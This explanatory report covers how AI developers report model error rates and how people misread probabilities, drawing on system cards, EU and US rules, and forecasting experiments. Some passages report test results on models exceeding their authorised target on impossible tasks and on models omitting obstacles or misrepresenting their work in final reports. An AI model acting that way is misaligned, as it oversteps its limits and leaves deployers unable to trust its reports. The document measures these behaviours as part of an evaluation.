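The policy made little difference overall for Astra, and the table doesn't give confidence intervals or the number of tasks. If OpenAI ran 1,000 separate tasks in each condition, the margin of error on the drop from 3.4% to 3.0% would be about plus or minus 1.5 points, so the drop could easily be chance. By the rule of three, finding zero destructive actions in 1,000 tasks would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%.

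OpenAI gives 95% intervals for one set of tests, in which it tried to trick the model into helping with dangerous requests. It also notes that one apparent decline from GPT-5.6 Sol in the image tests is not statistically significant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a small drop in results on election integrity as within the margin of error. These details help with those particular results, but a deployer needs the interval, or at least the number of cases, beside every rate it might act on.

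Much of the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card has no figures. Anthropic writes that the model "rarely" refused harmless requests, and that its performance on standard safety tests was "broadly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 5. This might be enough for an engineer comparing two versions, but a deployer calculating costs would need the refusal rate and would have to look for it in the body of the card.

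### The setup behind a score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page announcing the model, leads with very high scores. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates ordinary computer software. A firm that wants an agent to update its customer records should pay most attention to the OSWorld score.

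How much a model reasons before it answers can also change the result. In the announcement, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The rate was 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Astra. In the system card, what appears to be the same test has a rate of 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol "at maximum reasoning effort" and still 0% for Astra. OpenAI may have used different effort settings for the two GPT-5.6 Sol figures or counted different things. A deployer that runs a model at a lower setting to save money should look for results at that setting.

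Models do not always perform better at higher effort settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 at first reported that the model did best at "max" effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to "high", a lower setting.

Developers also often test a model without the safeguards in their own products. OpenAI did so for its main safety tests, to see how the model behaves by itself. In its honesty tests, it left out a standard prompt that it uses in all its own products to prevent deception. The results therefore look worse than ChatGPT's behaviour, but they may be more relevant to a deployer, because a company that builds its own product on the model writes its own prompt and may not include anything equivalent.

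Scoring rules can change which model comes out ahead. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, graders award each answer points against a list of criteria, so a score of 58 does not mean that 58% of the answers were right. Longer answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

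| | Original score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

Astra ranks first after the adjustment, but it was behind both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra before. The adjustment is reasonable, since clinicians have little time for padding, and OpenAI publishes both versions so that readers can see its effect. OpenAI also recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, on which Astra leads with or without the adjustment. But a clinic that has to know how often the advice would be harmful, as Penda did, would need a count of harmful answers, which it can't get from any of these scores.

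### Figures that change after release

The Astra scores in that table are revised values. OpenAI replaced Astra's original HealthBench scores on September 22, 19 days after launch, because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration. The change log omits the old values and the size of the correction. A hospital that chose a model using a copy of the card saved on launch day would have no reason to check the card again unless someone told it about the change.

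OpenAI also made other changes to the card that month. It added a caution that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in every setting, and it removed a chart it thought confusing. Anthropic's corrections to the Fable 5 card included several figures labelled with the wrong model's name. Keeping a public log of such changes is good practice. A developer that knows who its business customers are could also send them any correction to a figure they are likely to have used.

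Deployers also can't reliably track progress by comparing scores from different cards. OpenAI warns that its tests, graders and policies change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones. When a card includes results for an older model, they may come from a later version of that model than the one OpenAI tested at launch. A deployer that wants to know whether an upgrade will reduce its errors should compare the two models within a single card or, preferably, run both on its own cases.

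### Scores that count abstentions

Some tests score a model higher for abstaining than for answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, introduced one called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining. The overall score runs from −100 to 100.

This improves on accuracy alone, which gives a model no reason to abstain. But a single score still omits information a deployer needs. Suppose model X answers every question and gets 70% right and 30% wrong. Model Y gets 50% right and 10% wrong, and abstains on the other 40%. Both score 40. If a company gains $1 from each right answer and loses $4 from each wrong one, X will lose it $50 per 100 questions, while Y will earn it $10.

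The scoring rule gives the harm from a wrong answer the same weight as the benefit from a right one. With equal weights, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. For the company in the example, the threshold is 80%. If a developer publishes the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, each customer can apply its own weights.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which it defined at the test's launch as the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly. That denominator is the least intuitive of those in the SimpleQA example. Model X answers 70% of the questions correctly but has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstains. Model Y's rate is 20%. A headline that presented this rate as the share of a model's answers that are wrong would be badly wrong.

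### Information about single outputs

All of these figures are aggregate rates. Developers also provide some information about individual outputs, but most of it is not a probability.

When an agent finishes a task, it usually reports what it did. If it writes that it could not open one of the files, the user knows where to check. These reports can partly substitute for per-case confidence, provided that the agent is honest about its difficulties. To test this honesty, OpenAI disabled the search tool that a task required and counted how often the model's final message failed to mention the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. In another test, on coding, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

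The trend has been mixed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November card, that the two newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A deployer that had learned to trust GPT-6 Astra's reports would have reason to check the newer models' reports more often, even if those models made fewer mistakes.

The share of clean reports (those that mention no obstacle) that are misleading depends partly on how often the agent runs into obstacles. Suppose it runs into an obstacle in 100 of 1,000 tasks. If it omits the obstacle from 20% of those 100 reports, 20 of its 920 clean reports are misleading, or 2.2%. If it omits the obstacle from 60%, the figure is 60 of 960, or 6.3%. A deployer can estimate its own rate of obstacles from its logs.

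A developer can also describe the kind of output in which a model tends to go wrong. Mythos 5.2 is a version of Anthropic's strongest model with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. In an exercise with teams of scientists, Anthropic found that the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Even without an error rate, a research company could act on this finding by having a specialist review every claim of novelty.

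A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities are the most direct source of numerical confidence, and some developers let customers retrieve them. OpenAI did so for GPT-4o, the model behind Penda's tool. If a model has to answer a claim form question with "yes" or "no", the probability of the word it chose can be used directly as a confidence score.

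These scores have two serious weaknesses. First, they can be poorly calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test were close to calibrated after its initial training on text, but much less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant. A deployer with records of outcomes can often correct this, as in the insurer's case. Second, the scores are less useful for models that reason at length before they answer. Once such a model has written in its reasoning that a claim comes to $4,200, it will give that answer a probability near 100%, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The token probability then measures how reliably the model copied its conclusion, and is only weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

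Longer outputs also have no single token whose probability can serve as a confidence score. A summary of a patient's history can contain 20 claims, each of which the model could have worded in many ways, so a low probability may only mean that the model had several good synonyms. A developer that wants to offer per-case confidence for such outputs has to build and test a separate measure, and should publish the test results along with the model's accuracy.

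### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the broadest duty to disclose accuracy. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used. Under Article 13, this should be the accuracy "which can be expected", and the instructions must describe any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for the groups of people on whom the system will be used.

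So the Act requires aggregate rates, and sometimes subgroup rates. Neither article mentions confidence intervals or requires a probability with each output. Article 13 does require, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret outputs, and reporting confidence for each case would be one way to provide it.

The phrase "which can be expected" sets a higher standard than most of the figures in the Astra card could meet. OpenAI says its hallucination rates are not what users should expect. But the duty may not fall on OpenAI, because the Act places it on the "provider" of the high-risk system. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model is normally the provider of that tool, so it has to state an expected accuracy for its own product even though it did not train the model.

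Article 53 requires the model's developer to give that company documentation that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is intended for, its architecture, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data. Error rates are not on the list. The Act does require developers of the most powerful models to document their evaluation results in detail, but for the authorities rather than for the companies that build on the models. A company making a hiring tool should therefore plan to run its own accuracy tests on the kind of job applications it expects.

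The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the most detailed expectations are in health care. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It recommended that a device's labelling describe its performance and known limitations, and suggested a model card as one way to present them. It also recommended that makers analyse results for relevant groups of patients and report the uncertainty of their estimates, for instance as confidence intervals. This goes further on statistical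 precision than the EU's text, but such guidance is not binding. It is also addressed to device makers, so it would not apply to a general-purpose developer whose model is one component of a device.

A separate federal rule covers the software in which hospitals keep their records. Since January 2025, developers of certified record systems have had to let users see 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supply as part of the system. These include measures of the tool's validity and fairness, both on data from the same source as its training data and on data from elsewhere. Having both helps with the insurer's problem of local cases that differ from the test cases, because a large gap between the two results would suggest that the tool may do worse on a hospital's own patients. However, a developer that has no results from outside data may mark those measures as unavailable. The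 rule does not require confidence intervals or a probability with each prediction.

In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the source attributes from the certification rules as part of a broader deregulation package. If the change takes effect, a hospital could still ask for the same figures when negotiating a contract. A large hospital system might well get them, but a small clinic buying a standard product would have much less power to insist.

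## Experiments on how people read probabilities and risk figures

A deployer that finds the right figure in a system card can still misread it. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake since the 1970s, mostly with medical tests, which, like many AI models, produce both true and false alarms. They typically give people the same facts in different wordings, so any difference in the answers must come from the wording.

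### One false-alarm problem in two formats

Suppose a bank uses a model to flag fraudulent loan applications. The developer could describe the model in conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one thing if another is true:

*2% of applications are fraudulent. If an application is fraudulent, the chance that the model flags it is 80%. If an application is honest, the chance that the model flags it is 5%.*

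To find the chance that a flagged application is fraudulent, the bank has to apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining a base rate with new evidence:

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 / 0.065 = 25%

The developer could also use natural frequencies, which are counts that start from one whole group and divide it up:

*Of 1,000 applications, 20 are fraudulent, and the model flags 16 of them. The other 980 are honest, and the model flags 49 of them.*

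The bank now only has to see that 16 of the 65 flagged applications are fraudulent, which is again 25%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. They counted an answer as right only if the number was exact and the student's notes showed a valid method. The students got 16% right when the problems used probabilities and 46% when they used natural frequencies. Of the 433 answers to the probability version, 69 were right and 67 repeated the test's hit rate. Someone at the bank who made this mistake would believe that 80% of flagged applicants were fraudsters, when only one in four is.

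Physicians did no better than the students. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems each, two stated in probabilities and two in natural frequencies. The physicians got 10% right with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) describes one of them, a 59-year-old clinic director. He put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 90%, by adding the test's hit rate to its false alarm rate. The right answer was under 8%. When he reached the problems in natural frequencies, he said "But that's so easy" and solved both.

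Later studies found much lower scores in both formats. In McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles, on average 4% of people solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, according to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. Weber and colleagues found that many of those who fail with natural frequencies convert the counts back into probabilities and then get stuck. They suspect that school is partly to blame, because it trains people to treat probabilities as the proper method.

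In all these experiments, readers had to work out the final figure themselves, but a developer can do this for them. Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, showed some doctors a tree diagram of 1,000 patients, in which 300 of the 350 with a positive test had the disease. Of these doctors, 84% correctly answered that 300 patients with a positive test had the disease, but only 35% gave the right probability that a patient with a positive test had it, 86%. So a developer that knows the base rate should state the result, for example "of every 65 applications the model flags, about 16 are fraudulent."

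But developers usually don't know their customers' base rates. At a bank where 0.2% of applications are fraudulent, only 3% of the same model's flags would be right, so the sentence about 16 in 65 would be easy to understand but wrong. A developer could publish versions of the sentence for several base rates, or supply a small calculator that generates it from the customer's own base rate.

Frequencies that leave out the base rate do not solve the problem. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer do not count statements such as "The model flags 80 of every 100 fraudulent applications and 5 of every 100 honest ones" as natural frequencies, because the reader still has to bring in the base rate. Percentages of groups ("5% of honest applications") don't help either. In a second study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 15 students did about as badly with these percentages as with probabilities for a single case.

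### Is it only easier arithmetic?

Natural frequencies require less calculation, and critics have asked whether that is their only advantage. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had partly tested this with a shorter version of each problem. For the bank, the short probability version would give a 6.5% chance that an application is flagged and a 1.6% chance that it is both fraudulent and flagged. The reader then divides 1.6 by 6.5, which is hardly more difficult than dividing 16 by 65. The students got 28% right with the short probability version and 50% with the short frequency version, so easier arithmetic explains only part of the gain.

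Hoffrage and Gigerenzer tested 96 medical students and interns. Their score was 18% with the long version in probabilities. It rose to 57% when counts replaced the probabilities, and to 50% when the probabilities were kept but shortened. With short counts it was 68%.

There are two competing explanations for the remaining gain. One is that human minds evolved to learn from counts of events. The other is that counts show the reader which group is part of which, and that anything else that shows this should work too. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) describes a randomised trial that is relevant to the second explanation.

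| | No diagram | With a diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities | 23% right | 68% right |
| Natural frequencies | 48% right | 73% right |

The choice between probabilities and counts made little difference when a diagram was included. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) found the same pattern across studies, with a smaller advantage for natural frequencies when both versions had visual aids or were short. Developers can therefore use counts and a diagram together before the dispute over causes is settled.

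Another objection is about scoring. Pighin and colleagues (2016) argue that one study reported a large benefit only because it marked wrong answers as right. For example, it accepted "12 out of 10,000" from people who had found the 12 true alarms but divided them by everyone tested rather than by everyone who tested positive. This criticism does not apply to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's strict scoring, but lenient scoring may help explain why results vary so much between studies.

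Natural frequencies also help only with problems that involve a base rate. Gigerenzer's *What are natural frequencies?* (2011) discusses two publications from that year that seemed to contradict each other. A review for Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, found that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. The other publication concluded that natural frequencies were not the best way to state the benefits and harms of a treatment. Gigerenzer traces the conflict to different definitions of the term. Readers don't have to combine a plain rate such as "5% of answers are wrong" with any other figure, so the experiments on Bayes' theorem give no reason to avoid the percentage.

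### "Half as many errors"

Developers often compare a new model with the old one when they announce it. "Half as many errors" gives only the relative change, while "1% of outputs are wrong, down from 2%" also gives the absolute change. In a medical example from Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, health organisations told women that mammography screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by 25%. In absolute terms, 4 in 1,000 women died of breast cancer within ten years without screening, and 3 in 1,000 with screening.

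Benefits look bigger when expressed in relative rather than absolute terms. In 1993 Malenka and colleagues asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective drugs, one described by its relative benefit and the other by its absolute benefit. Of these patients, 57% chose the first drug and 15% chose the second. In their Cochrane review, Akl and colleagues found that people rated relative reductions as larger than absolute ones and found them more persuasive, but understood them no better.

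The same relative change in error rate can be worth very different amounts to a deployer. The insurer in the earlier examples processes 10,000 forms a month, pays $2 for each check and loses $30 for each error it misses. If it always chooses the cheaper of checking every form and checking none, the amount it saves when the error rate halves depends on the starting rate.

| Old error rate | New error rate | Old monthly cost | New monthly cost | Saving |
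| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 10% | 5% | $20,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| 2% | 1% | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | $600 | $300 | $300 |

The first row shows the largest absolute improvement, but it is worth nothing to the insurer, which still has to check every form. The insurer therefore needs both rates, because even the absolute change is not enough. A developer could also describe the third row as a rise in accuracy from 98% to 99%, which sounds trivial although the errors have halved.

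Rates with different denominators cause a simpler mistake. If one model gets 1 answer in 40 wrong and another gets 1 in 25 wrong, the first is better, but a hurried reader may pick the second because 40 is more than 25. In 1999 Grimes and Snively asked 633 women at outpatient clinics which of two risks was greater. When both were rates per 1,000, 73% answered correctly, compared with 56% when both were written as "1 in" some number. A developer can prevent the mistake by writing 25 in 1,000 and 40 in 1,000, or 2.5% and 4%.

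### Words in place of numbers

Some developers describe how often a model fails in words, as Anthropic did when it wrote that Claude Opus 5.5 "rarely" refused harmless requests. People disagree about what such words mean. The best-known evidence concerns reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which define "very likely", for example, as a probability of at least 90%. In a study published in 2014 by Budescu and colleagues, members of the public in 24 countries read sentences from these reports and took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their readings were closer to the intended meaning when the number range appeared beside the word in each sentence.

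A misreading of this kind could cost the insurer an extra $5,000 a month. Suppose a developer writes that outputs are "very likely" to be correct, meaning 95%, and the insurer takes the phrase to mean 80%. The insurer will then check every output, although at 95% it should check none.

Even if everyone understood a word in the same way, it would be too imprecise for some users. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey that asked German emergency managers how probable a storm would have to be before they started to prepare. About 30% chose a probability of 50%, and about 35% chose 70%. A forecast of "likely" could not serve both groups as a signal to prepare. The paper also notes that the meaning of such words shifts with the severity and base rate of the event. "Rare" may therefore suggest one frequency for a spelling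 mistake and another for a wrong dose. Regulators have tried to standardise the meaning of frequency words in medicine leaflets, and the same problem arises each time a chatbot hedges an answer.

### Ranges, hedges and trust

Developers might leave out margins of error for fear that customers would trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this with official statistics in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, some participants read only that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Other participants read similar texts about tigers or global temperature.

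Average trust in the numbers was 4.5 on a seven-point scale when uncertainty was not mentioned, 4.3 when the numbers came with a range, and 3.5 when they came with a sentence saying they were uncertain. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The sentence also lowered trust in the people who produced the number by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range had no detectable effect on trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article and found that a range around the unemployment rate did not reduce trust in either the number or the statisticians.

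Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read an estimate that 17% of people in their seventies with COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a wide range, from 10% to 34%, lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 points out of seven, compared with 0.26 for a vague sentence about the uncertainty.

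Participants disagreed more than these averages show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, across several older studies, 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite. The sources in most of this research were public bodies, and customers may judge differently a company that is selling something.

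A small fall in trust is not necessarily bad, because people should put less weight on a number that could be far from the true value. It is more worrying for a deployer that readers seem to notice a range without noticing how wide it is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some participants and doubled it for others, and people thought the number about equally uncertain in every case. The insurer has to notice the width, because it needed a narrow range around the 5% error rate to rule out checking everything.

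Adding a single hedging word, as in "an estimated 116,000" instead of "116,000", did not make readers think the figure was more uncertain. A developer that writes "approximately 5%" is therefore probably telling its customers nothing about the margin of error.

### What expertise and numeracy change

The people who choose models for hospitals and banks are often experts in their field, but that expertise may not help them much in interpreting error rates. Whiting and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of how health professionals read information about the accuracy of tests. In the studies that asked doctors to pick out the correct definition of sensitivity, 76–88% did. But when health professionals in 13 studies were asked to combine sensitivity and specificity with a base rate, the share who got it right ranged from 0% to 61%. Most overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result.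 In one study, 56% thought disease was more likely after a negative result than before the test.

This weakens the case for publishing sensitivity and specificity and leaving deployers to work out what share of their alarms are false, because many would get it wrong.

Years of practice made little difference. In two of the studies, qualified doctors did no better than medical students, and in another, 29% of newly qualified doctors were right compared with 15% of more experienced ones. Research experience helped in both studies that looked at it. Doctors' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. In one study, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood the standard terms, but only one could define any of them when interviewed.

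Numeracy, or skill with numbers, affects which format works. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those already good with numbers. Diagrams may be better for everyone else. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, a 2015 editorial, describes a study in which grids of symbols helped patients with low numeracy more than other patients. Mathematically trained people can do well even with probabilities, according to Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*.

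Training can narrow these differences. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study in which 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant from conditional probabilities. After they learned to turn the probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% could. A deployer could teach its staff the same method, which they could use with any model it bought.

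### From a right answer to a better decision

Most of these experiments measured whether one person, in one sitting, could work out or rate a number. Ben-Shlomo and colleagues also asked 874 doctors what they would do for a fictional patient who had tested positive. Of those who read only a text with the test's sensitivity and specificity, 12% gave the right probability of disease and 56% chose to treat. Of those who also saw the tree diagram, 35% gave the right probability and 64% chose to treat, though the difference in treatment could be due to chance. A graph for converting one probability into another had similar effects. The trial can't show whether the additional treatment was an improvement, because treating, waiting and ordering a biopsy were all defensible choices.

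People who decide for an organisation also have to find the number in a long document. Zhelev, Garside and Hyde (2013), in *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare decision makers*, asked people to read a review of a test's accuracy and report its main points as if to a policy committee. Those with little experience of such reviews skipped large parts and relied almost entirely on the review's conclusions. Their reports often ignored the statistical uncertainty, and some turned cautious findings into firm recommendations. The study was small, but its task closely resembles that of a manager briefing colleagues on a system card. It suggests that a developer should put the error rate, its denominator and its range in the summary, since many readers will read no further.

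Unlike the participants in these experiments, an organisation can ask a statistician, use a spreadsheet and learn from its own results. If the bank wrongly expects 80% of its flagged applications to be fraudulent, it should discover the mistake within weeks by investigating each one, but it may never find out if it rejects them all automatically.

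## Experiments with weather forecasts

The US National Weather Service has included the chance of rain in its forecasts since 1965. Regular readers see many of these probabilities and find out within a day or so whether it rained. Weather is therefore a good subject for testing whether people make better decisions when they are given a probability.

Roulston and colleagues ran an early test in 2006. Participants acted as a town's winter road manager and used temperature forecasts to decide whether to pay for salt or risk larger losses from ice. According to Mylne, one group knew only the typical size of forecast errors, much as a deployer might know only a model's aggregate error rate. A second group also saw how uncertain each forecast was, which is closer to per-case confidence. The second group made more money than the first, and its profits varied less. A third group also saw the chance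 of freezing, but did no better than the second.

### Salting the roads for 120 nights

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc of the University of Washington developed this game further in experiments they published in 2012. LeClerc (2014) describes them in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. In the main experiment, 304 students each managed the roads for 120 simulated nights. Each night the computer showed a forecast of the lowest temperature. The student rated their trust in the forecast, chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt, and entered their own estimate of the temperature. The computer then revealed the actual temperature. If it was 32°F (0°C) or lower and the roads had no salt, the student lost $6,000. At the end, students received $1 in real money for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, the amount left by salting every night.

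Salting breaks even under the cost-loss model when the chance of freezing is $1,000/$6,000, or 16.7%. One group of students saw only the forecast temperature. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage ("a 20% chance") and the other as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The fourth group saw the temperature and a computer program's advice on whether to salt. The program applied the break-even rule, so a student who always followed its advice would have done as well as possible in the long run.

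The forecasts were off by 3.3°F on average for 60 of the nights and by twice as much for the other 60. The table shows the results for students who received the more accurate forecasts first. LeClerc measured the long-run average cost of each choice, so that luck would not affect the comparison.

| What students saw | Cost per night above the best policy | The same, with doubled error | Trust (1–5) |
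| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |
| *Salting every night* | *$76* | *$0* | |

Showing students the chance of freezing cut the avoidable cost by about a third and raised their trust in the forecast. Percentages and frequencies worked about equally well, probably because students did not have to combine the figure with a base rate.

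But every group did worse on average than someone who ignored the forecasts and salted every night, mainly because students took too many risks. Leaving the roads unsalted at a 25% chance of freezing saves $1,000 on salt but loses an average of $1,500 in penalties. Students in the percentage group who reported using a cut-off gave an average of 31%, nearly twice the break-even point. Of the 155 students who saw the chance of freezing in either form, only two described weighing the price of salt against the penalty.

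The percentage made decisions worse just above the break-even point. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw it failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% of those who saw only the temperature. Seeing the percentage helped elsewhere, for instance by reducing wasted salt on nights with a 10% to 16% chance of freezing. The insurer in the earlier examples could have the same problem. It should check any output with more than a 6.7% chance of error, but an employee who sees "90% likely to be correct" may well think that is good enough.

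### After the forecasts got worse

LeClerc looked separately at 22 nights on which students should have salted at either level of forecast error. When the error doubled, students who saw the chance of freezing salted more often (72% of the time, up from 64%), while those who saw only a single temperature salted less often (58%, down from 63%). The second group could not tell from the forecast that the risk had risen, and they seem to have reacted to bad forecasts by taking fewer precautions.

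This is a reason for deployers to use per-case confidence when a model's cases become harder, provided the model's confidence falls as its errors rise.

However, the format made no significant difference among students who had the less accurate forecasts first. Even after the forecasts improved, these students' choices cost $165 to $179 a night more than the best policy, whichever format they saw. They also trusted the more accurate forecasts less than the other students did (2.4 compared with 2.9). Similarly, a deployer whose first months with a model go badly might make poor use of it after it improves, even if its confidence is stated well.

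### Advice and false alarms

The advice was the best available, but students abandoned it after only three nights on average. In the more accurate block, the program recommended salt on 42 of the 60 nights, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of those. The recommendations were right, because salt is cheap compared with the penalty, but they probably looked like a waste of money to the students.

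In a second experiment, some students read how the program calculated the break-even point, and others read why following its advice would pay off over time. Neither explanation significantly raised trust or lowered costs. In a third experiment, students who saw both the advice and the chance of freezing did better than students who saw only the temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination works best, but no group saw the chance of freezing without the advice, so the experiment can't show whether adding the advice helped.

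Giving fewer false alarms might also win back trust. LeClerc and Joslyn tested this in an experiment published in 2015. The penalty was $5,000, so the break-even point was 20%. The program recommended salt at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing, depending on the group. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on costs, trust or how closely students followed the advice. At the 20% threshold, adding the chance of freezing to the advice cut the average cost from $1,050 a night to $991, and students followed the advice more closely. The best possible average was $920.

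The share of false alarms ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment is weak evidence about tools whose warnings are mostly right. It is more relevant to uses such as the screening programme described earlier, where 85% of the model's flags were false. The developer of such a model could show the probability that each flag is correct. Doctors would then expect most flags to be false and could see which ones were more likely to be real.

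In a 2018 experiment by Mu and colleagues, which Mylne also reviews, people made better decisions when they saw how likely and how severe the weather would be than when they saw only the colour of a colour-coded warning. Penda's red alerts also combine likelihood and severity, so showing the two separately might help clinical officers too.

### Forecasts that change before the event

In October 2016, forecasters warned of historic winds in western Washington State for the coming Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm had fallen, but the forecasters did not immediately tone down the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and the forecasters faced heavy criticism for exaggerating. Burgeno (2022), in *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*, gives this as an example of forecasters' common worry that people will lose trust in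 a forecast that changes.

In three experiments with 683 students, Burgeno and Joslyn tested how changing a forecast affects trust in it. The students advised schools on whether to close for snow. They saw a forecast on Monday for Wednesday's snow and another on Tuesday, made their choice, and then learned how much snow fell. In the first experiment, their average trust rating out of 6 was 3.45 for forecasts that stayed the same and proved right, 3.25 for those that changed and proved right, and 2.96 for those that stayed the same and proved wrong. The second experiment had a similar result. In the third, the difference between changed but right forecasts and unchanged but wrong ones was small enough to be due to chance.

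Students also seemed to understand what a revision meant. In their own estimates of the snow, they gave far more weight to Tuesday's forecast than to Monday's. They were more cautious after a revision. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was only four inches, they closed 23% of schools if the forecast had changed and 9% if it had not.

A fourth experiment used forecasts adapted from a real storm, in which the sizes of revisions and errors varied naturally. This time, larger revisions slightly increased trust, while larger errors reduced it. Burgeno suggests that the revisions gave students useful information about how uncertain the forecast was.

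A revised forecast most closely resembles an AI developer's correction to a figure for a model that customers already use, such as OpenAI's change to GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after launch. Burgeno's results support publishing such corrections promptly, because a revision lowered trust by only 0.1 to 0.3 points in the first three experiments, even before students knew which forecast was right.

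The results apply less well to error rates that change with each new model. Forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday for the same snowfall predict the same event, and the later one is usually more accurate. A new model's error rate describes a different model and often comes from a different test, so deployers can't treat it as an update of the old figure unless the developer explains what changed.

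### Do these results hold more widely?

Most participants in these experiments were students at one American university. For their broader review, *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) identified 327 studies of how probability information affects protective decisions and intentions. Nearly all the studies that compared probabilities with single-value forecasts found that probabilities improved decisions, trust or understanding. The review lists 15 such studies, but Joslyn is an author of at least eight, so they are not all independent.

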